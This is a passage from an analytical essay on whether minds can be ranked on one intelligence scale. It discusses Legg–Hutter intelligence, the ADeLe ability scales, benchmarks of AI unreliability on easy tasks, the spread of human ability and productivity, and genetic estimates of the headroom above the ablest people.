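If abilities vary independently, the chance that one of two minds outranks the other on every ability is one in 2 for two abilities, one in 512 for 10, and one in 131,072 for 18. But if the abilities rise and fall together perfectly, one mind always outranks the other. Kelly is therefore right that minds needn't fall into a single ranking, but whether a particular group of minds does has to be tested.

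He also asks why the limit of intelligence couldn't be "us". On his own view, that question makes sense only for one ability at a time, and he says calculators and search engines already outperform people at some abilities.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They accept much the same definition of general intelligence as Legg and Hutter, the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but they deny that anyone can turn this into a single number without arbitrary choices. Someone has to divide the tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. For any way of doing this, they argue, there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

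Suppose a machine scores 95 at mathematics and 40 at understanding everyday scenes, and a person scores 60 and 90. The machine wins by 78.5 to 69 if mathematics counts for 70% of the total, but the person wins by 75 to 67.5 if the two abilities count equally. The ranking depends on the weights, and no fact about either mind determines which weights to use.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind's intelligence familiar to the extent that it works like typical human intelligence, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and in their view, AI's is the strangest yet. AI has a different architecture from any brain and did not evolve to find food or a mate, so it should have unexpected strengths and weaknesses.

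Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of software that recognises objects in pictures. Researchers can make it mistake one object for another by changing a picture in ways no person would notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that such software is often responding to real patterns in the data that people can't see, though critics have taken its mistakes as proof that it understands nothing. People also make absurd mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody thinks this shows that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre error doesn't show that a system is stupid, nor does a high score on an IQ test show that it is broadly capable.

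Their argument has a limit, which they nearly state themselves. They say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", so some comparisons come out the same way under almost any weights. The arbitrary choice of weights matters when each mind is better at something important.

### Why the general factor doesn't help

The general factor may not provide a single scale for all minds, even though it comes from test results and not from anyone's choice of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a pattern that holds within one species may not hold outside it. This argument is much stronger than their other one, which cites the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human abilities are largely separate. That one is weak because Carroll found a general factor in every set of human test results he re-analysed.

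Limb length shows why a scale that ranks people can fail to rank other species. Among people, long arms tend to go with long legs, so a statistician could extract a general factor of limb length and rank everybody on it fairly well. But a gibbon's arms are longer than its legs, as almost no human's are. For its size, it would rank high on arm length and low on leg length. The human factor describes how arms and legs vary together among people, so it gives no single rank to an animal with other proportions.

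The problem is worse for machines because the population keeps changing. Suppose three AI models score 1, 2 and 3 on a test of knowledge, and also 1, 2 and 3 on a test of reasoning. The scores correlate perfectly, and one factor accounts for all the differences between the models. Then two companies release new models, one scoring 3 for knowledge and 1 for reasoning, and the other scoring 1 for knowledge and 3 for reasoning. The correlation across all five models is now zero, so the single factor has disappeared even though the first three models haven't changed.

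In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that two factor analyses of language models, done a few months apart, found different factors. They say the method works for people because human populations are stable enough.

None of this rules out a general factor across species. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) looked for one in published reports on 62 primate species, and found that species with more records of tool use also tended to have more records of innovation, social learning and deception. That is the right kind of evidence for a scale of primates, but it wouldn't show where to put an octopus or a language model.

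### A measure that doesn't mention people

Legg and Hutter's measure is the strongest reply to all this, because it does produce a single number and its definition makes no reference to human beings. They define the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and $\mu$ is one of them. An environment takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so it can be a maze, a chess opponent or a stock market. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count the most. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem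 does not apply.

A toy version has two agents and three environments. The Learner works out simple patterns quickly but plays board games badly. The Champion plays one board game perfectly and otherwise acts at random. The bit counts are far too small to be realistic, which keeps the sums short.

| Environment | Learner's reward | Champion's reward | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
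| One of two levers always pays | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| The two levers pay in turn | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 9 |
| The board game | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | 2 |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. The Learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/32 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.138, and the Champion scores about 0.079. The measure ranks the Learner's broad ability above the Champion's narrow one because the board game, which the Learner nearly always loses, is complicated and so has little weight.

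The most serious objection, shown in the last column, is that the ranking depends on the choice of universal machine, because a program's length depends on the language the machine runs. On machine 2 the board game is a built-in command, so it takes only two bits, while the levers take more than before. The Learner now scores 0.034 and the Champion 0.255, which reverses their order even though the agents and environments are the same.

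Switching from one universal machine to another changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. This difference matters little for very long programs, but it matters here because each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a translator of just 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Defenders can insist on a simple machine with no board games built in, but they would need a way to decide which machine is simplest, and the usual way is to measure each machine's complexity on another machine.

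The other main objection is that nobody can calculate the score. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require knowing which of the shorter programs ever finish, and Turing showed that no general method can determine this. The score is also a sum of infinitely many terms. Legg and Joel Veness (2011) instead estimated a version of it from a random sample of short programs in one very small programming language. Better learning methods generally scored higher, but the result still depends on the language.

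Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say they use the score for the idea that intelligence is a continuum with an upper end, not literally. They accept that the abilities of real systems may be jagged compared with people's. They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of present or future human interest. This would make the measure more relevant, but it would also make it depend partly on human judgement, and a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about the ideal agent.

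Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly call the formula an elegant example of Model X. It is better than most because someone could defend the principle that simpler tasks count for more without relying on a human point of view. But that principle doesn't settle how much weight each task should get.

### Eighteen scales instead of one

Another approach replaces the single number with several scales that don't depend on who else took the test. Zhou and colleagues built 18 of them, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a task is and its volume, meaning how long it takes.

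Each scale has a written guide that describes levels 0 to 5 and above, with three examples of each. A rater decides how much of each ability a question demands, without looking at who got it right. In one classic test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

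Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests in this way. Five people also rated a sample and discussed their ratings until they agreed. The average correlation between the agreed ratings and the model's was 0.86.

To measure a system's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the system's success rate at each level of demand and find the level at which it falls to 50%. Llama 3.1, a large 2024 model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of those questions correctly. If somebody repeated the hardest ones 500 times, the percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3. Unlike the percentage, the ability score is meant to describe the system independently of the mix of questions, and it doesn't change when other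 models join the comparison.

The 15 models in the study, all now old, had different profiles of strengths and weaknesses. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Training models to reason step by step made even fairly small ones better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and modeling other minds. So a small reasoning model could be better than a much larger one at logic but worse at history. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, the scales also account for contradictory claims about whether AI can reason, because the tests behind those claims demanded very different levels of the same abilities.

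The scales have some predictive power, which is the best evidence that they measure something real. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. Given one question that the model had answered correctly and one that it had not, the program identified which was which about 84% of the time, and 75% of the time for kinds of tests that were not in its training data.

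### Anchoring the scales to everybody

The same level on two scales, such as level 4 in logic and level 4 in history, need not be equally impressive. The original scales assumed, as a rule of thumb, that each step up divides the share of the world's population who would succeed by ten. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the ten with a measured base, $B$, for each scale. Going up three levels then divides the share of people who succeed by $B^3$.

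| Scale | Fitted base $B$ | Effect of going up three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 33,000 times fewer people succeed |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 times fewer |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 5 times fewer |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | Half as many |

If these figures were right, a difference of three levels would be enormous on one scale and small on another, so any average of the 18 raw levels would be meaningless. Romero and colleagues also report that, on the adjusted scales, current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other abilities. Groups of people should have uneven profiles too. Romero and colleagues suggest that the pupils who take the PISA tests may be above the world average at monitoring their own thinking and below it in everyday knowledge.

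The figures are shaky, though, because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. The researchers took questions with known results, such as a PISA problem about walking speed that 19% of pupils solved, and asked language models what share of all living people would solve each one. To check the method, they asked the models to predict a whole sample's results from those of one group within it. The typical error was 3 or 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles, but 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. On TIMSS, the models also ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately than the group's unadjusted results did. The predictions were moderately good for the United States and England, but had almost no relation to the real results for a set of countries that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

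The choice of population also matters. "Everybody" includes babies and people with dementia, so a machine can reach the world average more easily than the average of healthy adults, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge.

### Easy questions for strong systems

The models in the ADeLe study are far behind today's best, so its results may not show whether strong systems are still uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants.

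The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to about 86%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the top score of 92.4% to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some weaker models did far worse, and one scored only 18.6%. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those than with text. Kelly and colleagues contrast these results with recent AI achievements in mathematics, including computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People who can contribute to that work can normally also do simple visual tasks such as counting mugs.

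This is strange intelligence in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, but two details make it less dramatic. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since anyone who is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also a biased sample, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five leading models had failed it at least once in four tries and the failure looked absurd. A test of people chosen in a similar way, with questions such as the product of two 20-digit numbers, could make human intelligence look equally strange.

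The five best models also got at least one answer right in each of the 136 question families. They lacked reliability, but that gap is much smaller than the one between a nutcracker and a person with a notebook.

### Better at everything that matters

If one mind does at least as well as another at every task on a list, and better at some, every set of positive weights ranks it higher. Model X and Model Y therefore give the same ranking, and the comparison needs no unit or total. The choice of weights can change the ranking only when each mind does better than the other on at least one task.

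Kevin Kelly himself makes a comparison of this kind when he predicts that machines will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". This could turn out to be false, so it is meaningful to speak of a machine that is better than people at everything they do. He reasons that a general-purpose mind must make trade-offs, and so can't match specialised ones. But to surpass people, it only has to beat people, who make trade-offs too. It doesn't have to match the best chess program at chess, and it can pass a chess position on to a chess program.

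Genewein and colleagues similarly define superintelligence as a system that does better at virtually every task people care about than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could in ten years using 2010 technology. One could check task by task whether a system meets this definition, without giving it an overall score.

The words "people care about" are necessary, because no mind is better than another at every conceivable task. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper includes a proof of this for computable environments. For example, a mouse would do better than Einstein with a box that gives a reward only to someone who behaves exactly as that mouse would. There are also less artificial exceptions. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, was better than university students at recalling where numerals had flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second.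 Two people later matched him after much practice, but even if they had not, few would have concluded that chimpanzees and humans can't be ranked.

Comparing minds task by task still requires people to decide which tasks matter. This takes less agreement than a single scale would, because people who accept the same list can disagree about how much mathematics should count compared with tact. If a machine were better than every person at everything on the list, they would all have to call it more intelligent, even if none of them could say by how much.

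## How far apart people are in measured ability

Yudkowsky thinks people's abilities are bunched closely together, and AI Impacts thinks they are spread out. IQ scores can't settle this because they only rank people. But some abilities can be measured in a natural unit with a true zero. If one person can repeat ten digits and another five, the first has twice the span, however other people score.

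### Wechsler's ratios

David Wechsler, the psychologist who created the most widely used intelligence tests for adults, collected measurements of this kind in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). He drew on about ninety studies, the largest of which covered nearly 100,000 people. The measurements included physical traits, from height to kidney weight, and performance, from running 60 metres to sorting cards.

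For each trait, Wechsler ranked people and compared the 2nd person in every 1,000 with the 999th by dividing the larger measurement by the smaller. He left out the first and last so that a single extreme result wouldn't determine the ratio.

| Trait | Ratio of 999th person to 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
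| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning test | 3.81 |

The ratios were higher for more complex traits, but even for mental traits they were mostly around two or three to one. Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they usually believe.

Two of these ratios mean little, because neither IQ nor temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit has a true zero. The temperatures of the two bodies in the first row differ by less than 1% when measured from absolute zero. On today's IQ scale, the 2nd and 999th people would score about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If psychologists had set the average at 1,000 instead of 100, the same two people would score about 957 and 1,043, a ratio of 1.09.

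Selection also narrows some of the ratios. The heights came from American soldiers, and the army turned away very short men.

The psychologist William Stephenson, who reviewed the book, accepted its ratios for physical traits but doubted those for mental ones. Even among applicants to University College London, the 2nd and 999th candidates scored 50 and 400 on an intelligence test in the entrance examination, a ratio of 8 to 1. He added that a longer test would widen the gap, and that the ratio depends on what counts as a unit.

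### Digits, milliseconds and words

Digit span is the longest list of digits a person can repeat after one presentation. In *Some Memory Span Test Problems*, an early study of a single class, spans ran from 5 to 12 or 13 digits and averaged between 8 and 9. Repeating the digits backwards was harder, with spans from 4 to 10. In both cases, the longest span was about two and a half times the shortest, as Wechsler would have expected.

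Training can take a person far outside that range. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 that a student of ordinary ability raised his memory span from 7 digits to 79 with about 230 hours of practice. He was a runner and learnt to group the digits into race times. His span for letters stayed at about six, so he had acquired a method for digits rather than a better memory.

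Reaction times vary by a similar ratio. David Woods and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a button when a signal appeared, and the average time was 231 milliseconds. Few healthy adults average much below 180 or much above 350, a ratio of roughly two to one. But reaction speed is only loosely correlated with intelligence. When Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford (2001) tested 900 Scots in their fifties, the correlation was 0.31 for a single signal and 0.49 when people had to choose between four buttons.

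Marc Brysbaert and colleagues (2016) estimated that the average 20-year-old American knows 42,000 English words, not counting inflected forms such as plurals. Their estimates were 27,000 for the bottom 5% and 52,000 for the top 5%, a ratio of 1.9. Some of the variation between people comes from how long they have had to learn, since the average 60-year-old knows about 6,000 more words than the average 20-year-old.

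Even with a natural unit, the ratio depends on what we count. Suppose nearly everybody knows the 25,000 most common of those words. If we count only the rarer words, the person at the 5th percentile knows 2,000 and the person at the 95th knows 27,000, a ratio of more than 13 to 1. Similarly, there are ten million times as many lists of 12 digits as lists of 5, so someone could call a range of 5 to 12 digits enormous.

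A ratio between people also can't show whether the human range is wide without a comparison with animals and machines. For memory span, Nobuyuki Kawai and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2000) reported that a chimpanzee named Ai could remember the order of five numerals on a screen. Her task was different, but she was at about the level of the weakest member of that class. A cheap memory card holds billions of digits. On this one ability, the human range is wide compared with the space below it but negligible compared with the space above.

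### Papers, prize problems and programs

The differences look much larger when researchers measure what people produce. In 1957 William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for promoting eugenics, counted the papers and patents of staff at large research laboratories. AI Impacts reports that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Zener (1968) describes a typical case where more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small group wrote most of the papers.

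Nintil's *Newton hypothesis* points out that Shockley's sample included Los Alamos and Brookhaven, which hired only strong scientists. The spread in paper counts therefore appeared among people who were already well above average and had long training. But paper counts measure ability imperfectly. Some staff presumably had jobs that didn't involve publishing, and heads of large groups can put their names on other people's work. *Productivity of a Scientist* adds that papers differ in length, since a leading physics journal allows four pages and a sociologist may need a dozen for the introduction.

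AI Impacts also cites one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and the top score was 100. Most entrants are keen mathematicians, and many of them train for the contest, so the zeros reflect the difficulty of the problems. If the organisers added 50 points of routine calculus, nearly everybody would get those points, and the ratio between the best score and the worst would fall from infinity to 3 to 1. The original scores still show, as the easier test would not, that some people can solve problems on which many good students make no progress.

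People often say that the best computer programmers are ten times as productive as the worst. In *What Does 10x Mean?*, Steve McConnell calls this one of the most replicated results in software research and says it holds among people with the same experience. The most famous evidence is a 1966 experiment by Grant and Sackman, in which the slowest of 12 professionals took 170 hours to debug a program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

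That ratio is wrong, as Prechelt (1999) explains in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*. The ratio mixes people who worked at a terminal with people who had to wait two hours for each result. Within either group, the largest gap was 14 to 1. Some of the slowest programmers had also used a more laborious programming language, and without them the gap was 9.5 to 1. In *Programmer Variability*, Dickey attributed only a 5 to 1 gap to the programmers themselves.

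Prechelt's more general objection is that the gap between best and worst grows with the number of people tested, because a larger group is more likely to include someone even slower. He therefore compared typical members of the slower and faster groups, using results from 61 programming tasks. A typical member of the slowest quarter took two or three times as long as a typical member of the fastest quarter. A typical member of the slower half took about twice as long as one in the faster half.

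Later data gave somewhat larger differences. In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen analysed 21 tasks and found that a programmer at the 90th percentile was on average four times as productive as one at the 10th. Over a third of the variation within a task came from the same person doing better on some tasks than on others, not from lasting differences in skill.

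In one of his tasks, only 15 of 100 professionals produced an acceptable solution. Among those 15, the programmer at the 90th percentile was just 1.26 times as productive as the one at the 10th. Comparing only the successful programmers leaves out the 85 who failed, and so makes the professionals look more alike in ability than they were.

In many ordinary jobs, the differences are modest. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reports that the top 10% of workers in these jobs produce about a quarter of all output. On average, they are therefore about three times as productive as the rest, which is close to Wechsler's ratios. In science, book sales and start-up companies, the top 10% account for between a third and nearly all of the total.

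### How small advantages multiply

Shockley suggested how large differences in output could come from small differences in ability. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists the eight hurdles that he thought a scientist has to clear to publish a paper:

1. Think of a good problem.
2. Work on it.
3. Recognise a worthwhile result.
4. Decide when to stop and write it up.
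5. Write adequately.
6. Learn from criticism.
7. Submit the paper to a journal.
8. Persist with any changes the journal wants.

If $p_1$ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, $p_2$ the second and so on, then

$$\text{output} \propto p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_8$$

A scientist who is 50% better than average at every step has an output of

$$1.5^8 \approx 25.6$$

times the average. If the eight abilities added up instead of multiplying, that scientist would produce only 50% more.

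The example works only if the average scientist's chance of clearing each hurdle is at most two in three, because someone 50% better would otherwise need a chance above 100%. At most 4% of the average scientist's ideas would then become papers. If the average chance were 80%, even a scientist who cleared every hurdle would publish only six times as much as the average scientist.

If the abilities were unrelated, a scientist 50% above average at all eight steps would also be so rare that none would ever have lived. Suppose that for each ability Wechsler's 999th person scores 1.5 times the average and his 2nd person scores the average divided by 1.5, which makes the ratio between them 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Then only one person in 500 is as good as the 999th person at any one step, and only one in $500^8$, or about $4 \times 10^{21}$, is that good at all eight.

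We can apply the model to a real population by comparing the output of the 2nd and 999th people. Let $r$ be the ratio between those two ranks on each ability, and assume that each ability follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With eight abilities, the ratio in output is $r^{\sqrt{8}}$ if the abilities are unrelated and $r^8$ if they are perfectly correlated.

| Ratio on each ability | Ratio in output, abilities unrelated | Ratio in output, abilities move together |
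|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 256 |
| 2.25 | 10 | 657 |
| 3 | 22 | 6,561 |

Real abilities are partly related, so the true figure should be between the two columns. Twofold or threefold differences in each ability are therefore enough to produce Shockley's tenfold gap or a larger one.

Shockley's explanations could account for the gap, but they may not be its actual cause. Entropic Thoughts' *Publish Your Observations!* treats them as speculation and only the distribution itself as an observation. Luck could produce a similar pattern, and so could early success, since a scientist with a well-known paper can more easily get money and assistants for the next one. Jørgensen tested the second possibility on programmers. If early success makes later success easier, the gaps should be wider among people with more experience, but he found that they were about the same. That favours Shockley's kind of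 explanation for programmers working alone on set tasks. Scientists compete for grants and fame, so for them the question is still open.

If the model is roughly right, Yudkowsky and AI Impacts can both be correct about the same people. Wechsler already thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than other very able people, and that this small advantage leads to vast differences in what they produce. Yudkowsky can use this to explain Einstein's achievements without supposing that he had a very different kind of mind. But he can't then treat the short distance between Einstein and the village idiot on his line as a sign that the difference between them matters little. AI Impacts was writing about performance on tasks people care about, and by that standard the range is wide, though it can't infer that someone who writes ten times as many papers as another person is ten times as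 able.

The same arithmetic applies above the human range. A mind 50% better than the best scientist at each of the eight steps would produce 26 times as much, if the scientist was not already close to perfect at any of them. But one very weak step can cancel the gains from all the others. A mind 50% better at seven steps and a twentieth as good at the other would produce about 15% less than the scientist. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on such processes, similarly warns that after people improve several stages, the remaining ones become severe bottlenecks.

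### Whether ability stops paying near an IQ of 120

Many people believe that intelligence helps only up to a point. *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial than Moderately High Intelligence?* (Warne, 2025) traces this idea to several writers. The psychologist Dean Simonton in 1976 and the journalist Malcolm Gladwell in 2008 put the point at an IQ of 120, which about 9% of people exceed, while David Feldman in 1984 put it at 150. If they were right, people would already be near a practical ceiling, because greater ability would not help even with the most demanding human work.

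To test this, researchers need a measure that separates the very able from one another. Ordinary school tests can't do that because the best pupils all get nearly everything right. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, avoided this problem by giving 12-year-olds the SAT, a test for university applicants. The study's five groups total over 6,000 people, according to Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001).

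Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their scores at age 13. Over 25 years later, those in the top quarter were much more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research, obtained a patent or reached an income in the top 5%. Even the bottom quarter had done far better than the general population.

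Among the 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, whom Kell (2013) followed for nearly three decades, 44% earned doctorates and 15% held patents. In a separate group of 259 equally high scorers from a Duke University programme, the figures were 37% and 9%. In the general population, under 2% have a doctorate and about 1% have a patent.

Education explains only some of this. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, compared 1,586 people in the top 1% with others who had the same level of degree. At every level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), those with higher mathematics scores at age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

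Test scores at 13 leave most of the differences in people's later lives unexplained. Among 160 participants who had published or patented something by age 48, Lubinski and Benbow report that mathematical, verbal and spatial ability together accounted for 18% of the differences in the kind of work they had done. The scores also partly reflect upbringing, because a child who does well on the SAT at 12 has usually had good teaching. The psychologist Dona Matthews, quoted in Nature (2016), worries about the many children such tests miss.

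Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested whether the benefits of higher ability stop at an IQ of 120 among ordinary people. They used four long-running studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain and measured outcomes such as income, education and health. Ability in youth accounted for between 0.2% and 26% of the differences between people, depending on the outcome. If benefits stopped at 120, a curve that flattens out should have fitted much better than a straight line, but on average curves explained only another 0.1% of the differences. The researchers found no point beyond which more ability stopped helping.

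A sample of that size should contain only about 66 people with an IQ above 145, so it is good evidence about IQs around 120 but weak about the extreme top. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth covers the extreme top but not the general population. Together they make it very unlikely that success stops rising with IQ at 120. But both relate success to people's rank in ability, so they can't be used to measure how much more ability each step up in rank represents.

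The best evidence on the other side comes from Sweden. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) compared the earnings of about 59,000 men with their scores on the army's test for conscripts. Average ability rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Big Think took this to mean that ability helps a person only up to a point.

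That doesn't follow, because the researchers measured how able high earners are, which doesn't show how much able people earn. Suppose that salaries rise steadily with ability among 1,000 men, but that 10 of them, picked at random, also make a fortune from an investment. The 10 richest men will then be of about average ability, even though abler men still earn higher salaries. The army's test also sorts men into only nine bands, and the highest includes everybody in the top 4%, so it could not have distinguished an IQ of 130 from one of 160.

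## What genetics says about the room above the ablest people

Tests can only measure the ability of people who have been born. But if researchers know roughly how gene variants combine to make one person more able than another, they can estimate how able someone would be with a combination that nobody has had yet.

### Why people still differ in ability

Natural selection may have favoured intelligence, but the better gene variants still haven't spread to everybody, partly because new mutations keep arriving. Each child is born with about 70 small changes in its DNA that neither parent had. Most do nothing, but perhaps one or two are slightly harmful. Selection removes these slowly, because their carriers have almost as many children as everyone else.

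Suppose each person receives $U$ new harmful variants, and selection removes a fraction $s$ of the existing ones in every generation. The number per person, $L$, stops growing when removals match arrivals:

$$sL = U, \quad \text{so} \quad L = \frac{U}{s}$$

When each generation adds one new variant and selection removes 0.1% of the old ones, everybody carries about 1,000. Geneticists call this stock the mutational load. If selection were ten times as strong, the load would fall to 100 but never reach zero.

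Chance determines which of a parent's variants a child inherits, so some people carry more than others. If the average person carries 1,000, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32. If every variant did the same small harm to the brain, somebody with 900 would be about three standard deviations above average in ability but would still carry nine tenths of the usual number.

There is some direct evidence that harmful variants of this kind affect ability. Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues (2023) examined the protein-coding DNA of about 450,000 British adults and found eight genes in which rare damaging variants were associated with lower cognitive performance. But load is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Other variants may persist because they help with one thing and hurt another, or because they have too little effect on survival for selection to act on them.

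### Broken rocket cars

Yudkowsky put Einstein close to the village idiot because their brains have nearly the same design. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes the inference some people draw from this, that a machine that reached the bottom of the human range would pass the top almost at once. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. An inventor whose own car is slower than all of them might expect it to match the fast ones soon after it reaches two miles an hour. But a crawling rocket car with a broken fuel tank needs only an afternoon's repair, whereas the inventor's car might need two centuries of engineering.

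The ablest people may have a less damaged copy of the same design everyone else has. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. Mutation and selection would produce a spread of human ability even if the design were very hard to improve, so the spread is little evidence that better minds are easy to build.

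Grace allows for an exception. The spread in human intelligence would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. It would also be informative if people differed mainly because recent improvements were still spreading through the population.

Her argument is about how hard it is to improve a mind, not whether a better one is possible. Mutational load suggests that one is, because even the ablest people carry harmful variants. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and the highest of 100 billion random draws from a bell curve is about 6.7 standard deviations above the average. In the example above, a person at that level would still carry nearly 800 harmful variants, and repairing them would require no new design.

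### Hsu's sum

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu estimated that about 10,000 variants, each with a very small effect, account for the ordinary genetic differences in intelligence. Nobody has ever had the better version of all of them, so he concluded that people far more intelligent than anyone in history are genetically possible.

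The sum is simplest if each variant has a good and a bad version, the two are equally common, and all have effects of the same size. Everybody has two copies of each gene, so a genome is like 20,000 tosses of a coin:

1. The average person has 10,000 good copies.
2. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{20{,}000 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}$, or about 71 copies.
3. The best possible genome has 20,000 good copies, which is 10,000 more than the average.
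4. It is therefore 10,000 ÷ 70.7, or about 141, genetic standard deviations above the average.

Hsu's rougher calculation leaves out the second copy and gives about 100. The best genome has a one in $2^{20{,}000}$ chance of arising by luck, and that number has more than 6,000 digits, so the genome's absence from history is not evidence that it is impossible.

The estimate of 10,000 variants was shaky. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people, looking for about 40 extra differences per standard deviation in ability, but the noise was still 50 to 100 differences after averaging. However, the answer depends only on the square root of the number of variants, so 2,500 variants instead of 10,000 would give 71 standard deviations instead of 141.

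How common the bad versions are matters more. If their frequency is $p$ and there are $N$ variants, the distance from the average to the best genome is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2Np}{1-p}}$$

genetic standard deviations. The table works this out for 10,000 variants, then converts the result into ordinary standard deviations of IQ, depending on how much of the variation between people is genetic.

| Frequency of the bad versions | Genetic standard deviations | In IQ, if half the variation is genetic | In IQ, if a twentieth is genetic |
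|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 141 | 100 | 32 |
| 10% | 47 | 33 | 11 |
| 1% | 14 | 10 | 3 |

Hsu thinks most of the variants are fairly uncommon and mostly harmful, which favours the middle row. All these figures would be somewhat lower if the variants had unequal effects.

In Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu translated his estimate into IQs of around 1,000, "if the scale were to continue to have meaning". It would not, because an IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, or one person in a number with nearly 800 digits, and no population is that large. Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) mocked Hsu for this and for treating genes as knobs that could simply be turned up to the maximum. The complaint about IQ is fair but does not affect the count of variants. The complaint about knobs is more serious, because it raises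 the question of whether the effects of thousands of variants add up.

### What DNA can predict so far

Researchers look for these variants with genome-wide association studies, which compare many people's DNA at millions of places and estimate how each variant relates to a trait. They can then add up the estimated effects of all the variants a person carries to get a polygenic score.

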